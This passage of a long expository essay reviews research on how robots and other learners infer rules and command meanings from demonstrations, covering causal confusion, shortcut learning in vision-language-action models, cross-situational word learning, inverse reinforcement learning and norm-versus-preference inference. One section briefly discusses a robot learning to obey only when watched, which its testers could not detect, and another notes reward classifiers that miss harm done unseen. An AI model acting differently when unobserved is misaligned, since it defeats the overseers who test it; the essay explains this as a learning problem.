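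The learner's prior can come from rules it has already learnt instead of being built in. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* reports that people normally take a rule to forbid causing an outcome on purpose, but not letting it happen. In its experiments, people who had learnt three rules about consequences tended to expect the next rule to be about consequences too. Likewise, a robot that had learnt in the library that "people's belongings" matter could start with that idea in the canteen.

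### When a narrow rule gains without a counterexample

Tables with nothing but plates would be informative if somebody had picked the objects as examples. Suppose a trainer wants to show the robot what "clear" covers, in a canteen with 100 kinds of movable object, 20 of them dishes. If the rule covers everything, the trainer shows any particular kind with probability 1/100. If it covers only dishes, the probability is 1/20. Each dish is then five times as likely under the narrower rule, and after three dishes the ratio is 5³ = 125. In general, a rule h that covers |h| cases gives n examples the probability

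P(examples | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

provided it covers all of them. This is the size principle: of the rules that fit, the narrower one gains with every further example.

The principle applies only if the examples are drawn from the cases the rule covers. Nobody chose the twenty tables to illustrate anything. Diners leave plates on tables whatever the staff's rule is, so the ratio stayed at 1. An observer that assumes such scenes were chosen as examples will learn rules that are too narrow, such as "remove white plates" in a canteen where all the plates are white. Varied examples also protect against this, because a rule that covers a saucer, a steel jug and a tray cannot be very narrow.

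In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that the size principle, which psychologists knew from word learning, helps explain the fine distinctions people draw between moral rules. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether it also helps explain how people judge whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island inhabited by two invented peoples, Hibbles and Glerks, with about a third of each people wearing ribbons. A video then labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from one people, as "against the rule". If the rule covered everybody and the four were a random sample of offenders, the probability that all four came from a particular people would be 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, for a people that made up 20% of the island, and 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, for one that made up 80%.

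As predicted, the adults applied the rule to the other people less often when the offenders came from the small group (28% of the time) than when they came from the large one (48%). But the difference is much smaller than the probabilities would justify, and Partington and colleagues conclude that people may lean towards rules that apply to everyone. Participants may also have doubted that the video showed a random sample. Among 120 children, those aged seven and eight used the proportions, while the five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody.

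### The brake light

Unlike the observer described so far, a neural network that learns by imitation has no list of rules to compare. It relies on any cue that lowers its loss. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but only the first network's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians. The first predicts the recorded braking very well but fails on the road, because the light now comes on only after the network has already braked.

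The three researchers reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by showing the learner its demonstrator's previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Learners that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong they predicted unseen demonstrations better than the other learners but still scored lower. de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated driving study by other researchers. A network that also saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator better, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collisions varied a lot. Testing a robot on held-out records from the same canteen would therefore not expose a misleading cue, because the cue is just as reliable in those records.

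To fix this, they first trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, so that every guess about which inputs matter had its own policy. They then tried policies out and kept the inputs associated with high total reward. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. But a robot learning a norm usually has no reward to measure, so it would need their other method, asking the demonstrator.

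Some researchers deny that confusion about causes is the problem and instead blame the drift of cloned policies into states that no demonstrator visited. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and call the problem a "standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name. Inferring rewards instead of copying actions doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot tasks in which learners learned the wrong reward function even from large numbers of human comparisons between behaviours.

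### What varied data cures

Current robots often run on vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one without ever showing it the instructions. On three sets of simulated tasks it still succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time, because each scene went with a single task. On a fourth set, where the same bowls, stove and drawer served several tasks, it managed 9.8%, against 97.4% for a model that received the instructions. An inequality explains why:

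I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action a and the instruction ℓ reveal about each other once the scene v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If the scene determines the instruction, the right side is zero, and the data contain no link between words and actions to learn from. The robot therefore needs to hear different commands in the same canteen as well as the same command in different places. If it has heard only "Clear the table" in the canteen, it may have learnt only to clear tables whenever it is in a canteen.

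Such models can ignore even a plain prohibition. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that one model completed a task in 96.7% of 30 trials after being told not to do it. The wording did affect the model's internal activity, since a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from that activity with over 99% accuracy. The models in the study used the words only when the scene alone didn't determine the task.

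Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, exposed another shortcut by swapping the requested object with another one and recording where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models almost always went to where the object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials, although its attention to the object's name shifted to the object's new position. The researchers then blocked the route by which the instruction affects movement without passing through the image. On a stricter count, successful reaches rose from 29 to 64. In the original scenes, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with that route blocked, so tests in those scenes alone would not have shown that the route was harmful.

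Adding variety can make learning worse if each task keeps its own setting. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a real robot arm on two instructions, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the positions, the robot tended to follow the camera angle and ignore the instruction, and its success rate was 0.2. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the rate rose to 0.75. But when they increased the number of camera positions in a simulation from two to ten and gave each task its own position, success in new combinations fell to zero. Similarly, a robot that sees "Clear the table" in ten rooms with entirely different furniture and objects may learn a separate habit for each room, so at least some of the objects have to appear in more than one room.

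Designers can also remove misleading demonstrations. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book out sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. But in the demonstrations, each movement mostly appeared with one background colour. Filtering out the demonstrations that strengthened this link brought the robot's success rate to 84%.

Sometimes the cue must be removed from the learner's input. Guo and colleagues trained a small add-on network to correct a large robot model by imitating an operator who takes over when the model goes wrong. The network's target was the operator's action minus the model's action. If the network also receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action out and end up imitating the operator from scratch. They proved that this happens with any training set, so more data does not help. They withheld the input, and on a real socket-insertion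 task two hours of human data raised success from 10% to 53.3%.

### Rules that agree wherever the observer can look

Variation helps the robot tell two rules apart when they disagree about a situation it gets to observe. "Obey the supervisor" and "obey the supervisor while somebody is watching" never disagree in the robot's records, because the robot itself was watching each time. Each record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a million records leave the odds between the two rules unchanged. Rules that expire create a similar problem. Before the expiry date, no observation can distinguish "leave notebooks alone" from a version that expires on that date, just as none can distinguish green from what philosophers call "grue", which means green before some date and blue afterwards.

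A preference for short rules favours plain "obey". That rule is probably the norm, but it may describe the staff poorly, since people do slack off when the supervisor goes home. The longer rule is much more plausible than quus. The training data also do not determine what the robot itself will do when it is alone, and its designers will have trouble finding out because they test it by watching it. Developers of language models face the same problem when their example conversations fit more than one rule they might have intended.

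A hidden camera would narrow the gap because it records people who believe they are alone, which lets the learner distinguish "obey" from "obey while you think somebody is watching". The staff would have good reason to object, though.

### Choosing scenes and asking questions

An observer needs far fewer scenes if it can choose them. If a laptop lies on one canteen table in a hundred, a robot that waits will see about a hundred tables before it learns anything about laptops, but it needs only one table if it can put a laptop there itself. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) applies this idea to two simulated control tasks, where changing the starting situation was enough to expose misleading inputs without asking the demonstrator anything.

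When questions are possible, the observer should ask where its candidate rules disagree. de Haan and colleagues scored each situation X by

D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))

Here π_G is the policy that relies on the set of inputs G, π_mix is the mixture of all such policies, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actions they choose. The expert answers questions about only the highest-scoring situations. In the two control tasks, this worked with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about states the learner has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of questions in one task and tens of thousands in the other. In the Atari games, the questions didn't help, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

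The robot can also ask about situations that no observer will ever see. For example, it could ask the supervisor, "Should I leave the laptop alone even if nobody is here?" If she says yes, that is good evidence of what she wants, but weak evidence of what her staff do after hours.

Demonstrators give some hints about their reasons without being asked. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator looked to steer a cloned policy towards the features that mattered to her. A worker who glances at the name on a notebook before leaving it in place reveals part of her reason for doing so.

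If she says the reason aloud, "Leave it, it belongs to someone", that sentence can replace the napkin and notebook examples in the table above, and it also covers umbrellas and lunchboxes. But people sometimes give reasons that are incomplete or merely polite. Even if her reason is honest, Kripke's sceptic would ask what she means by her words. "Someone" might include the canteen's owner, in which case the plates belong to someone too. The robot would have to learn what counts as a belonging from further examples, as varied as those for "Clear the table".

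## Learning what a command means from people who carry it out

In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, Chen and Mooney (2011) built a program that learned to follow written directions by observing people who followed them. The program started with no knowledge of English, so it had to learn what words like "sofa" and "left" mean from the same observations it used to learn to interpret whole sentences.

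### Directions through three buildings

The directions came from an earlier study in which six people explored virtual buildings and then wrote down from memory how to get from one numbered position to another. Other people tried to follow the directions, and the researchers recorded every turn and step. The three buildings contained the same floor patterns, wall paintings and furniture in different arrangements. The 706 sets of directions connected 126 pairs of positions, and between one and 15 people followed each set. Styles differed a lot. For the same route, one writer mentioned a coat rack, another called it a "hatrack", and a third just listed turns and steps.

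A training example is a triple (e, a, w), where e is an instruction, a is the sequence of actions people took, and w describes the building, including its floors, paintings and objects. After training, the program must produce the actions for a new instruction and building. Chen and Mooney split the directions into single sentences and paired each sentence with the actions that most followers took. They discarded close to 300 sentences that matched no action, which left 3,236.

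The triple doesn't include what the writer meant. Someone who takes two steps and stops beside a sofa may have read "walk forward twice", "go to the sofa" or "go to the end of the blue hall". The program therefore assumes a hidden plan p, which produces the actions a when someone carries it out in the building w. There are many candidates for p. If a walk passes ten details that the writer could have mentioned, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose among them.

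The program starts from two simple plans. The basic plan contains only turns and step counts, so it leaves out the sofa even if the writer mentioned it. The landmarks plan adds everything the follower should see after each action, including many things the writer never mentioned.

To find out which details matter, the program builds a lexicon. For every word and every pair of adjacent words, it collects the landmarks plans of all the sentences that contain them. It treats the plans as graphs and repeatedly computes what pairs of them have in common, until no new common parts appear. "Go to the sofa" and "turn to face the sofa" go with different movements, often in different corridors, so after enough sentences the sofa is the only thing that all their plans share. Each candidate meaning m of a word w then gets a score:

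Score(w, m) = P(m | w) − P(m | not w)

The first term is the share of sentences with the word whose plans contain m, and the second is the same share among sentences without the word. Suppose a sofa appears in the plans of 90% of the sentences with "sofa" and 15% of the others. The score is then 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so the program keeps the pair. A stretch of wall that appears in 60% of plans whether or not the sentence has the word scores 0. Writers often leave the sofa out or call it something else, so the score doesn't require the word to appear whenever the sofa does.

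The program then uses the lexicon to refine each landmarks plan. It picks the highest-scoring pair whose word is in the sentence and whose meaning is in the plan, marks the meaning and crosses out the word. It repeats this until no words or pairs remain, then deletes the unmarked parts of the plan. Chen and Mooney use the sentences and their refined plans to train KRISP, a semantic parser that tolerates a fair amount of error in its training data. The trained parser translates new sentences into plans. An existing program called MARCO carries out the plans and can repair small mistakes, such as "two steps to the chair" when the chair is three steps away.

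Chen and Mooney compared the inferred plans with plans they had written by hand. Basic plans scored 66 out of 100, landmarks plans 59 and refined plans 78, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing steps. They then trained the parser on two buildings and tested it in the third. The table shows how often each system ended in exactly the right place.

| System | Single sentences | Whole routes |
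|---|---|---|
| Guessing actions without reading | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Parser trained on basic plans | 57.0% | 14.0% |
| Parser trained on landmarks plans | 22.0% | 2.7% |
| Parser trained on refined plans | 54.4% | 16.2% |
| Parser trained on handwritten plans | 58.3% | 26.2% |
| MARCO with its own language rules | 77.9% | 55.7% |
| People | not measured | 69.6% |

Basic plans do well on single sentences because many sentences describe only a turn or a few steps. Landmarks help on whole routes, where the program needs them to recover from small errors. The 16% success rate is low, but people managed only 70%, partly because some writers had misremembered the route. Even with perfect plans to learn from, the parser would have reached only 26%, which means much of the loss occurred after the program had inferred what people were doing. MARCO's engineers wrote its language rules by hand and tuned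 them on these data.

Although the program knew no English, the researchers gave it a list of possible actions and a label for every object, and they matched sentences to actions for it. A robot in a real canteen would have no such labels, so it would first have to recognise the plates.

### How much of the behaviour the learner has to see

Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, used the same directions to find out how much of each walk a learner needs. Their program starts with a lexicon of 141 entries that the researchers wrote by hand. It executes possible meanings of a sentence and passes the resulting actions to a validation function, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program then adds words from the best successful interpretations to its lexicon and adjusts its weights so that successful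 interpretations outscore the others.

In one version, V accepts only the exact path the person took, while in the other it accepts any path that ends in the same position. The program interpreted 65.3% of single sentences correctly when it learned from whole paths and 64.3% when it learned from final positions. For whole routes, the figures were 31.9% and 30.9%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

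The path mattered more for getting the meaning right. Artzi and Zettlemoyer also made a cleaned version of the data, without impossible directions or wrong turns, and wrote out the exact meanings of 105 test sentences. The program recovered 51% of these meanings after learning from paths, compared with 44% after learning from final positions. In both cases it reached the right place far more often than it found the right meaning. In an extreme example from Chen and Mooney, the unrefined landmarks plans always lead to the correct destination in the building where the program recorded them, but they don't correspond to the instructions.

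Final positions are informative because a wrong interpretation that works in one corridor usually fails in another. For the same reason, a robot could learn a good deal about "clear the table" from before-and-after photographs. It could not learn "carry this carefully" that way, since a careful worker and a careless one may leave the table looking the same.

Instructions also leave out steps that people take anyway. Someone who reads "go down the blue hall" may have to turn round first. Artzi and Zettlemoyer let their program insert such unstated moves before the stated ones. When they removed this ability in a development test, success on whole routes fell from 59% to 38%. A robot has to learn that "Clear the table" includes walking to the table.

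### People learn words across situations

Chen and Mooney's lexicon relies on what psychologists call cross-situational learning. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a stranger who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a field with a rabbit in it. The stranger can't tell from one scene whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or the grass, but can wait for more scenes. Someone who hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball doesn't know which word names which object. If they then hear "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog, they can match "ball" to the only object present both times. The same process of elimination helped the observer choose between rules for clearing a table.

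Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested whether people can do this with many words at once. They showed 38 students pictures of unusual objects, such as a rasp and a facial sauna, and played invented names in an order unrelated to the positions of the pictures. Each student tried to learn 18 names in each of three conditions, which had two, three or four names and objects per slide. Every name occurred six times, and each condition lasted 324 seconds. The students then heard one name at a time and picked one of four pictures, so guessing would have averaged 4.5 correct out of 18. They averaged more than 16 with two objects per slide, more than 13 with three and almost 10 with four. Before the test, many had told the researchers they were sure they knew none of the names.

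A second experiment, with 28 other students and four objects per slide, compared vocabularies of different sizes. On average, the students learned 5.1 of nine names after eight repetitions and 5.5 after twelve, but 9.5 of 18 names after six. When there are few objects in total, the same wrong ones keep appearing with a name. In a larger set, they appear with it less often. A robot that watches many kinds of task could benefit in the same way, because the objects it sees with one command would often be absent when it hears another.

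Infants can learn this way too. In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) taught six invented words to 55 infants, aged 12 and 14 months, in under four minutes. They used 30 slides, each with two shapes and two of the words. When the infants then heard one word and saw two shapes, 46 of the 55 looked longer on average at the right shape. At both ages, the preference was reliable for four of the six words.

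Researchers disagree about what learners keep in mind between scenes. Learners might gradually strengthen links between a word and everything present, or settle on one guess and replace it when it fails. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, favour a mixture, because people often retain some knowledge of several possible meanings but also form explicit guesses. *Cross-Situational Learning* reports that people strictly eliminate meanings when a scene leaves few possibilities, and rely on rough frequencies when it leaves many.

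Roembke and colleagues also note that most experiments teach a few words in simple scenes and test them immediately, so they show little about what people remember later. They add that people learn less across situations than when someone names one object at a time. Commands depend on verbs, and *Seeking Meaning* includes verbs among the words people can learn across situations. Trainers have taught parrots and dogs by letting them watch others respond to requests.

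### A policy or a reward for each command

A learner with records of commands and behaviour can learn a policy π(a | s, g) directly, or it can learn a reward function r(s, a, g) for each command g and let a planner choose the actions. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in simulated houses.

They used 76 house layouts and 1,413 tasks, with commands such as "go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bed." The demonstrator was a program that had computed the best route. The learner saw four small images of its surroundings in which every pixel already carried a label such as "bed". To infer rewards, Fu and colleagues used the maximum entropy version of IRL. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, it assumes that the demonstrator produces a path τ with probability

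P(τ | g) ∝ exp( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) )

so paths with more reward are more likely. Training changes the network's weights in the direction

Σ [ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_r(s, a)] · ∇r(s, a, g)

Here ρ_demo is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and ρ_r is how often an agent that plans with the current reward function does. The gradient ∇r is the direction in weight space that raises the reward for taking a in s. If the demonstrator goes to the sink more often than the planner does, training raises the reward for going there, and the reward stops changing when the two behave alike.

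With ten demonstrations per task, the learned rewards led to success in 51.9% of new tasks in familiar houses and 36.4% of tasks in new houses. A cloned policy, which Fu and colleagues trained on the exact optimal actions, succeeded in 19.6% and 8.5%, and never in new houses when the task was to move an object. The learned rewards had faults too, such as giving the agent reward for carrying the cup to the bed without putting it down.

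Some of this lead came from the planner, which had exact knowledge of every test house, while the cloned policy had to act on what it saw. A rival method with the same planner reached 28.3% in new houses. When an agent without a map had to learn each new task by trial and error, it succeeded only 8.0% of the time with the learned reward, and 14.9% when Fu and colleagues added hints computed from the map. Finding the goal was much of the problem, since the agent did hardly better with rewards that a network had learned from the true ones (9.2%). But with the hints, the agent reached 57.5% using those rewards, so noise in the rewards inferred from demonstrations also lowered success considerably.

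A goal can transfer where a motion doesn't because good behaviour depends on both the reward and the surroundings:

π* = plan(r, T)

where T specifies which states follow from which actions. A new house changes T but leaves the goal of "go to the fruit bowl" as it was. Fu and colleagues note that a fruit bowl detector could serve as the reward function in any house, whereas the route has to be different in each. A cloned policy combines goal and route in one mapping, so the learner can't keep the goal and replace the route.

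This argument assumes that the command sets the same goal everywhere. It did in the simulated houses, but "Clear the table" means putting plates on a rack when the robot is in the canteen and books on a trolley when it is in the library. A reward function for that command has to depend on the context as well, and a robot can't learn how from one place, however well it plans. The argument also assumes that the robot can plan in the new place. If trial and error would take too long or break things, as it might in a laboratory, a policy that works immediately may be the better choice.

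### Recognising when a task is done

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, learned rewards from finished results alone. Their method trains a classifier D(g, s), which estimates the probability that state s fulfils command g, together with a policy that tries to satisfy it. The policy's reward in each state is

r̂ = 1 if D(g, s) > 0.5, otherwise 0

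The classifier's positive examples are commands paired with correct results from an expert. Its negative examples are states the policy has reached, paired with the command it was trying to carry out. Training minimises

L(D) = −mean log D(g, s_expert) − mean log(1 − D(g, s_policy))

As the policy improves, the second term increasingly trains the classifier to treat successful attempts as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the policy's states by the classifier's output, discarded the top 75% and used only the rest as negative examples.

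The researchers tested the method in a small grid world of coloured blocks, with 990 commands such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, close to the 99.9% achieved by an agent whose reward they had programmed by hand. It did equally well on commands left out of training. But it needed more than 100,000 examples for its best results, and with 8,000 it succeeded only 60% of the time.

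The researchers then made red squares immovable. The agent's success on commands about red squares fell from 98% to 52%, because some of its usual methods no longer worked. Its classifier was still right about what counted as success, so they froze it and used it to train the policy further. Success partially recovered, to 69.3%, without any new expert examples. The experiment illustrates the difference between knowing what a command requires and knowing how to carry it out.

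The method can also handle commands that are hard to define in a program. A set of 36 commands to arrange blocks in shapes had 390 million correct results, and the classifier learned from 100,000 of them. People judged 58% of the agent's final arrangements correct. The figure was 92% with four blocks on the grid but 24% with eight, because blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

A classifier that is given only results has no information about rules for how to reach them. A robot could break a glass on the way to the rack and still receive the full reward if the camera shows only the table. Prohibitions often concern what happens during a task, so a robot needs to observe more of the behaviour to learn them.

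Researchers now use vision-language models, which take in images and text, to assess a robot's progress. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), such assessments guided further training of robots that had learned by imitation. Before this training, one robot put a toy giraffe beside its target bowl, and afterwards the robot put the toy inside.

### Robots that learn from far more demonstrations

Most robots that follow spoken or written commands today learn policies, and they make up for the weakness of copied motions by training on highly varied data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, traces the growth in training data from 130,000 recorded episodes for an early model, RT-1, to about 10,000 hours for π₀ and 20,000 hours for LingBot-VLA. LingBot-VLA's developers reported steady gains as they increased the data from 3,000 hours to 20,000.

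Large datasets don't guarantee that a robot uses the command. *VLA Grounder* (2026) describes audits that found robot instructions highly repetitive, and studies in which robots performed much worse when a command was reworded. The tests by Lian and colleagues showed that a robot can also often succeed from the scene alone. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* distinguishes robots that rely on the scene from robots that use the command only to select a familiar movement.

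*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that robots given a different but feasible command in a familiar scene often repeated what they had learned to do there. Its remedy is to compute each action with and without the command and amplify the difference. *CAST* (2025) instead adds alternative instructions for the same scenes to the training data. When several objects made more than one task plausible, a robot trained on the original labels often wavered between the possible actions, and one trained with the added instructions succeeded twice as often.

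Much of the robot data comes from people steering the robot remotely, which records the motor commands but is expensive. Videos of people at work are plentiful, but they don't contain motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) states the problem as learning one policy from a small set of records with commands, images and actions, and a much larger set that shows other bodies doing the tasks and has only commands and images. Even robots of the same make can respond differently to the same motor command. Burnwal and colleagues give low batteries, heavier loads and slippery floors as reasons.

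### Watching a different body

One solution is to reconstruct the missing actions from the position of the hand. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fitted people with head and wrist cameras and tracked 17 points on each hand. They treated the palm and two fingers as the robot's gripper and trained π₀.₅ on equal amounts of human and robot data. Since it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open, the robot learned from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper.

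In one test, the robot data showed how to put eggs in cartons, and only the human videos showed that the eggs should be sorted by colour. A robot trained without the videos had not learned to sort, and it placed 57% of the eggs correctly. With five hours of video, it placed 78% correctly. Videos from an unfamiliar home raised success at tidying a spice rack there from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new kinds of object rose from 53% to 63%.

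The videos helped only when the model had already trained on robot data from many tasks, places and robot bodies. Without that training, the model represented human and robot scenes quite differently. The more varied the training data, the more the two representations overlapped. Varied training therefore helped the model recognize when a hand and a gripper were doing the same thing.

Latent actions let researchers use video without tracking hands. A network compares successive frames and compresses what changed into a short code. As *HARP-VLA* (2026) explains, researchers can train the network on large amounts of unlabelled video, then use a little robot data to translate the codes into motor commands. The code may also pick up irrelevant changes, such as somebody walking past in the background. *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos* (2026)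 uses outlines of the hands to direct training towards relevant movement. After pretraining on human video alone, its model performed about as well on ten simulated two-armed tasks as models pretrained on large robot datasets. *EXE* (2026) splits each action into a positional part shared by people and robots and a part specific to the body.

A model can also learn by predicting images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis*, trained a network to produce a compact description h of the change about to happen, which then serves two purposes:

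next image = f_world(h, current image)

actions = f_act(h, joint positions)

Video without action labels trains h through the first equation, and labelled robot data trains the second. Yang and colleagues trained their model with action labels on 45 simulated tasks and tested it on five others. It succeeded in 13.0% of trials with no videos of the five new tasks, 34.4% after training on videos of the same type of robot doing them, and 28.8% after training on videos of a different type. Videos of the 45 original tasks alone didn't help, so the gain came from the videos of the new tasks.

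Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For moving a playing card away, videos of the same type of robot raised success from 2% to 42%, but videos of the other type left it at 1%. For putting an object in a basket, videos of the other type led to more success (45%) than videos of the same type (30%). In a task that required hitting a block with a hammer, the untrained model tried to grab the block. After watching videos, it picked up the hammer and tried to strike, but succeeded in only 12% of trials at best. It had apparently learned what the task required but could not yet do it reliably. This comparison used simulated videos of robots, which were easier to learn from than footage of people.

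Results on physical robots are also improving. In *X-World*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted a video model to recordings of people and robots, then trained it to produce actions. After final training on a real two-armed robot, the model averaged 81.7% over six tasks. That average alone doesn't show how much the human recordings contributed.

### Demonstrators who know that someone is learning

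A demonstration can fit several goals even when the observer recovers every movement. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, describe a table with a green and a red block close together and a blue block further away. A teacher who wants blue next to green could move the blue block over, but it would then be near the red one too. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear. In their simulations, the learner inferred the goal G of a demonstration d with

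P(G | d) ∝ P(G) · Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, G)

using its own policy to estimate how likely each action would be under each goal. Teachers received extra reward for demonstrations from which they could infer their own goal. Learners trained in a similar way on their own attempts. Together, these changes reduced ambiguity and sped up learning, especially when there were few demonstrations.

Canteen staff who clear tables have no reason to move in ways that benefit a robot. The people in the videos by Kareer and colleagues, by contrast, repeated assigned tasks and kept their hands in view of the camera. Sorting the eggs by colour was part of the assignment, so the robot never had to work out whether it was a rule or one person's preference.

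## Telling a shared norm from a personal preference

A robot in a working canteen has to tell shared norms from personal preferences. A diner who carries her tray to the rack may be following a rule, or she may just like leaving a clean table. Watching her again tomorrow won't help much, because she will probably do the same in either case. The robot can learn more by watching other diners, because a norm applies to everyone in the context, while preferences differ from person to person. If one diner after another takes a tray to the rack, a shared rule is a better explanation than many people happening to have the same preference.

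### Counting diners

Suppose the observer starts out thinking that a norm about trays is as likely as not. If there is one, it expects each diner to return the tray with probability 0.9, since some people forget. If there isn't, it expects 0.3, because a few people would do it anyway. Each returned tray is then three times as likely with the norm as without it, and after three diners have returned theirs the odds are

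(0.5 / 0.5) · (0.9 / 0.3)³ = 27 to 1

or a probability of about 0.96. The fourth diner leaves his tray on the table. That is seven times as likely without the norm (0.7 against 0.1), so the odds fall to 27/7 and the probability to about 0.79. One abandoned tray cancels nearly two returned ones, but it doesn't refute the norm, because the observer never expected everybody to comply.

Like the earlier calculation with the laptops, this one assumes that the observations are independent. Three visits by the same diner are not independent, so they count as one observation and raise the probability only to 0.75.

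Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, derive this for any learner who assumes that people have stable dispositions. In their model, each new person who does something multiplies the odds that it is typical of the group by

1 / [(1 − ε) · β/α + ε]

Here α is how often the behaviour occurs if it is typical, β is how often it occurs otherwise, and ε is the share of exceptional people in the group. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and no exceptional people, this gives the factor of 3 in the canteen example. If one person in ten is exceptional, the factor drops to 2.5. Repetitions by the same person add no further evidence.

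People behave roughly as the model predicts. Endress and Ahmed had 144 participants read about a traveller who spent ten days in each of several invented cities. In one version of a story, he saw the same woman at the bus stop every day, always in sunglasses. In the other, he saw a different woman in sunglasses each day. Across all the stories, participants judged that other residents were likely to do the same in 71% of cases when ten people had each done it once, and in 45% of cases when one person had done it ten times. They were also more inclined to think the locals found the behaviour morally acceptable when ten people had done it (72% against 62%).

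Readers of a written story can easily see that there are ten women in it, but with less help, people lose count of how many individuals they have observed. Woiczyk's *Learning Norms from Repeated Observations* reports four experiments with 2,104 people. In one, participants repeatedly watched colleagues arrive at work and tended to mistake the arrival time they had seen most often for the one that most colleagues kept to. A robot can avoid this mistake by keeping records per diner instead of per tray, as long as it can tell the diners apart.

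### When the diners have something in common

Different people's choices can also fail to be independent. Suppose the robot allows a one-in-five chance that the diners share a reason of their own for returning trays, for instance because they are all nurses from a ward that is strict about hygiene. Without a norm, each diner returns the tray with probability 0.9 if they share such a reason and 0.15 if they don't. A single diner's chance of returning a tray without a norm is still 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.15 = 0.3, as before. But three returned trays now raise the probability of a norm to only about 0.83, and it stays there however many of these diners the robot watches, because a shared reason and a norm make returned trays equally likely.

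The robot needs to see somebody from outside the group, such as a visiting electrician. It would also learn more in a canteen where the rack is far from the exit. Diners might all use a nearby rack because it is convenient, but few would cross a large room for that reason. A long detour can be informative even when only one demonstrator makes it, if the observer knows where she was trying to go.

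Some preferences are so common that they look like norms whichever diners are observed. The calculation above would classify even milk in coffee as a norm, though nobody demands it of others. People tend to make a similar inference. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 2,671 people, telling them that either 20% or 80% of others did a certain thing, and found that this changed their beliefs about what one ought to do. Inferring a norm from a common habit is reasonable in a community whose habits mostly follow its norms. The observer can check the inference by seeing whether anybody objects when a diner takes his coffee black.

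### What people infer from an abandoned tray

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested how people combine these clues. In their situations, an actor can comply with a possible norm or not, and a bystander can object or keep quiet. Both have desires, and Tan and Ong examined how the norm, the desires and the actions affect each other.

Tan and Ong compared three models of how norms and desires lead to action. In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also influences their actions directly, so someone may return a tray out of duty while wishing she could leave it. In the joint effect model, norms influence actions directly but don't change desires, much as Kant separated duty from inclination. In the desire mediation model, which Tan and Ong associate with Hume, norms influence actions only by changing what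 people want. They also tested two simpler models, one without norms and one without desires.

Two hundred adults in the United States read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, unaware that Casey is watching. Casey then either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street and Darcy sees it. Some participants estimated the models' inputs, such as how likely the norm was before the characters acted and how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there was a norm but Bailey didn't want to. Others saw what the characters did and then judged how likely the norm and the desires were. The table shows how closely each model's conclusions correlated with these later judgments, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

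| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
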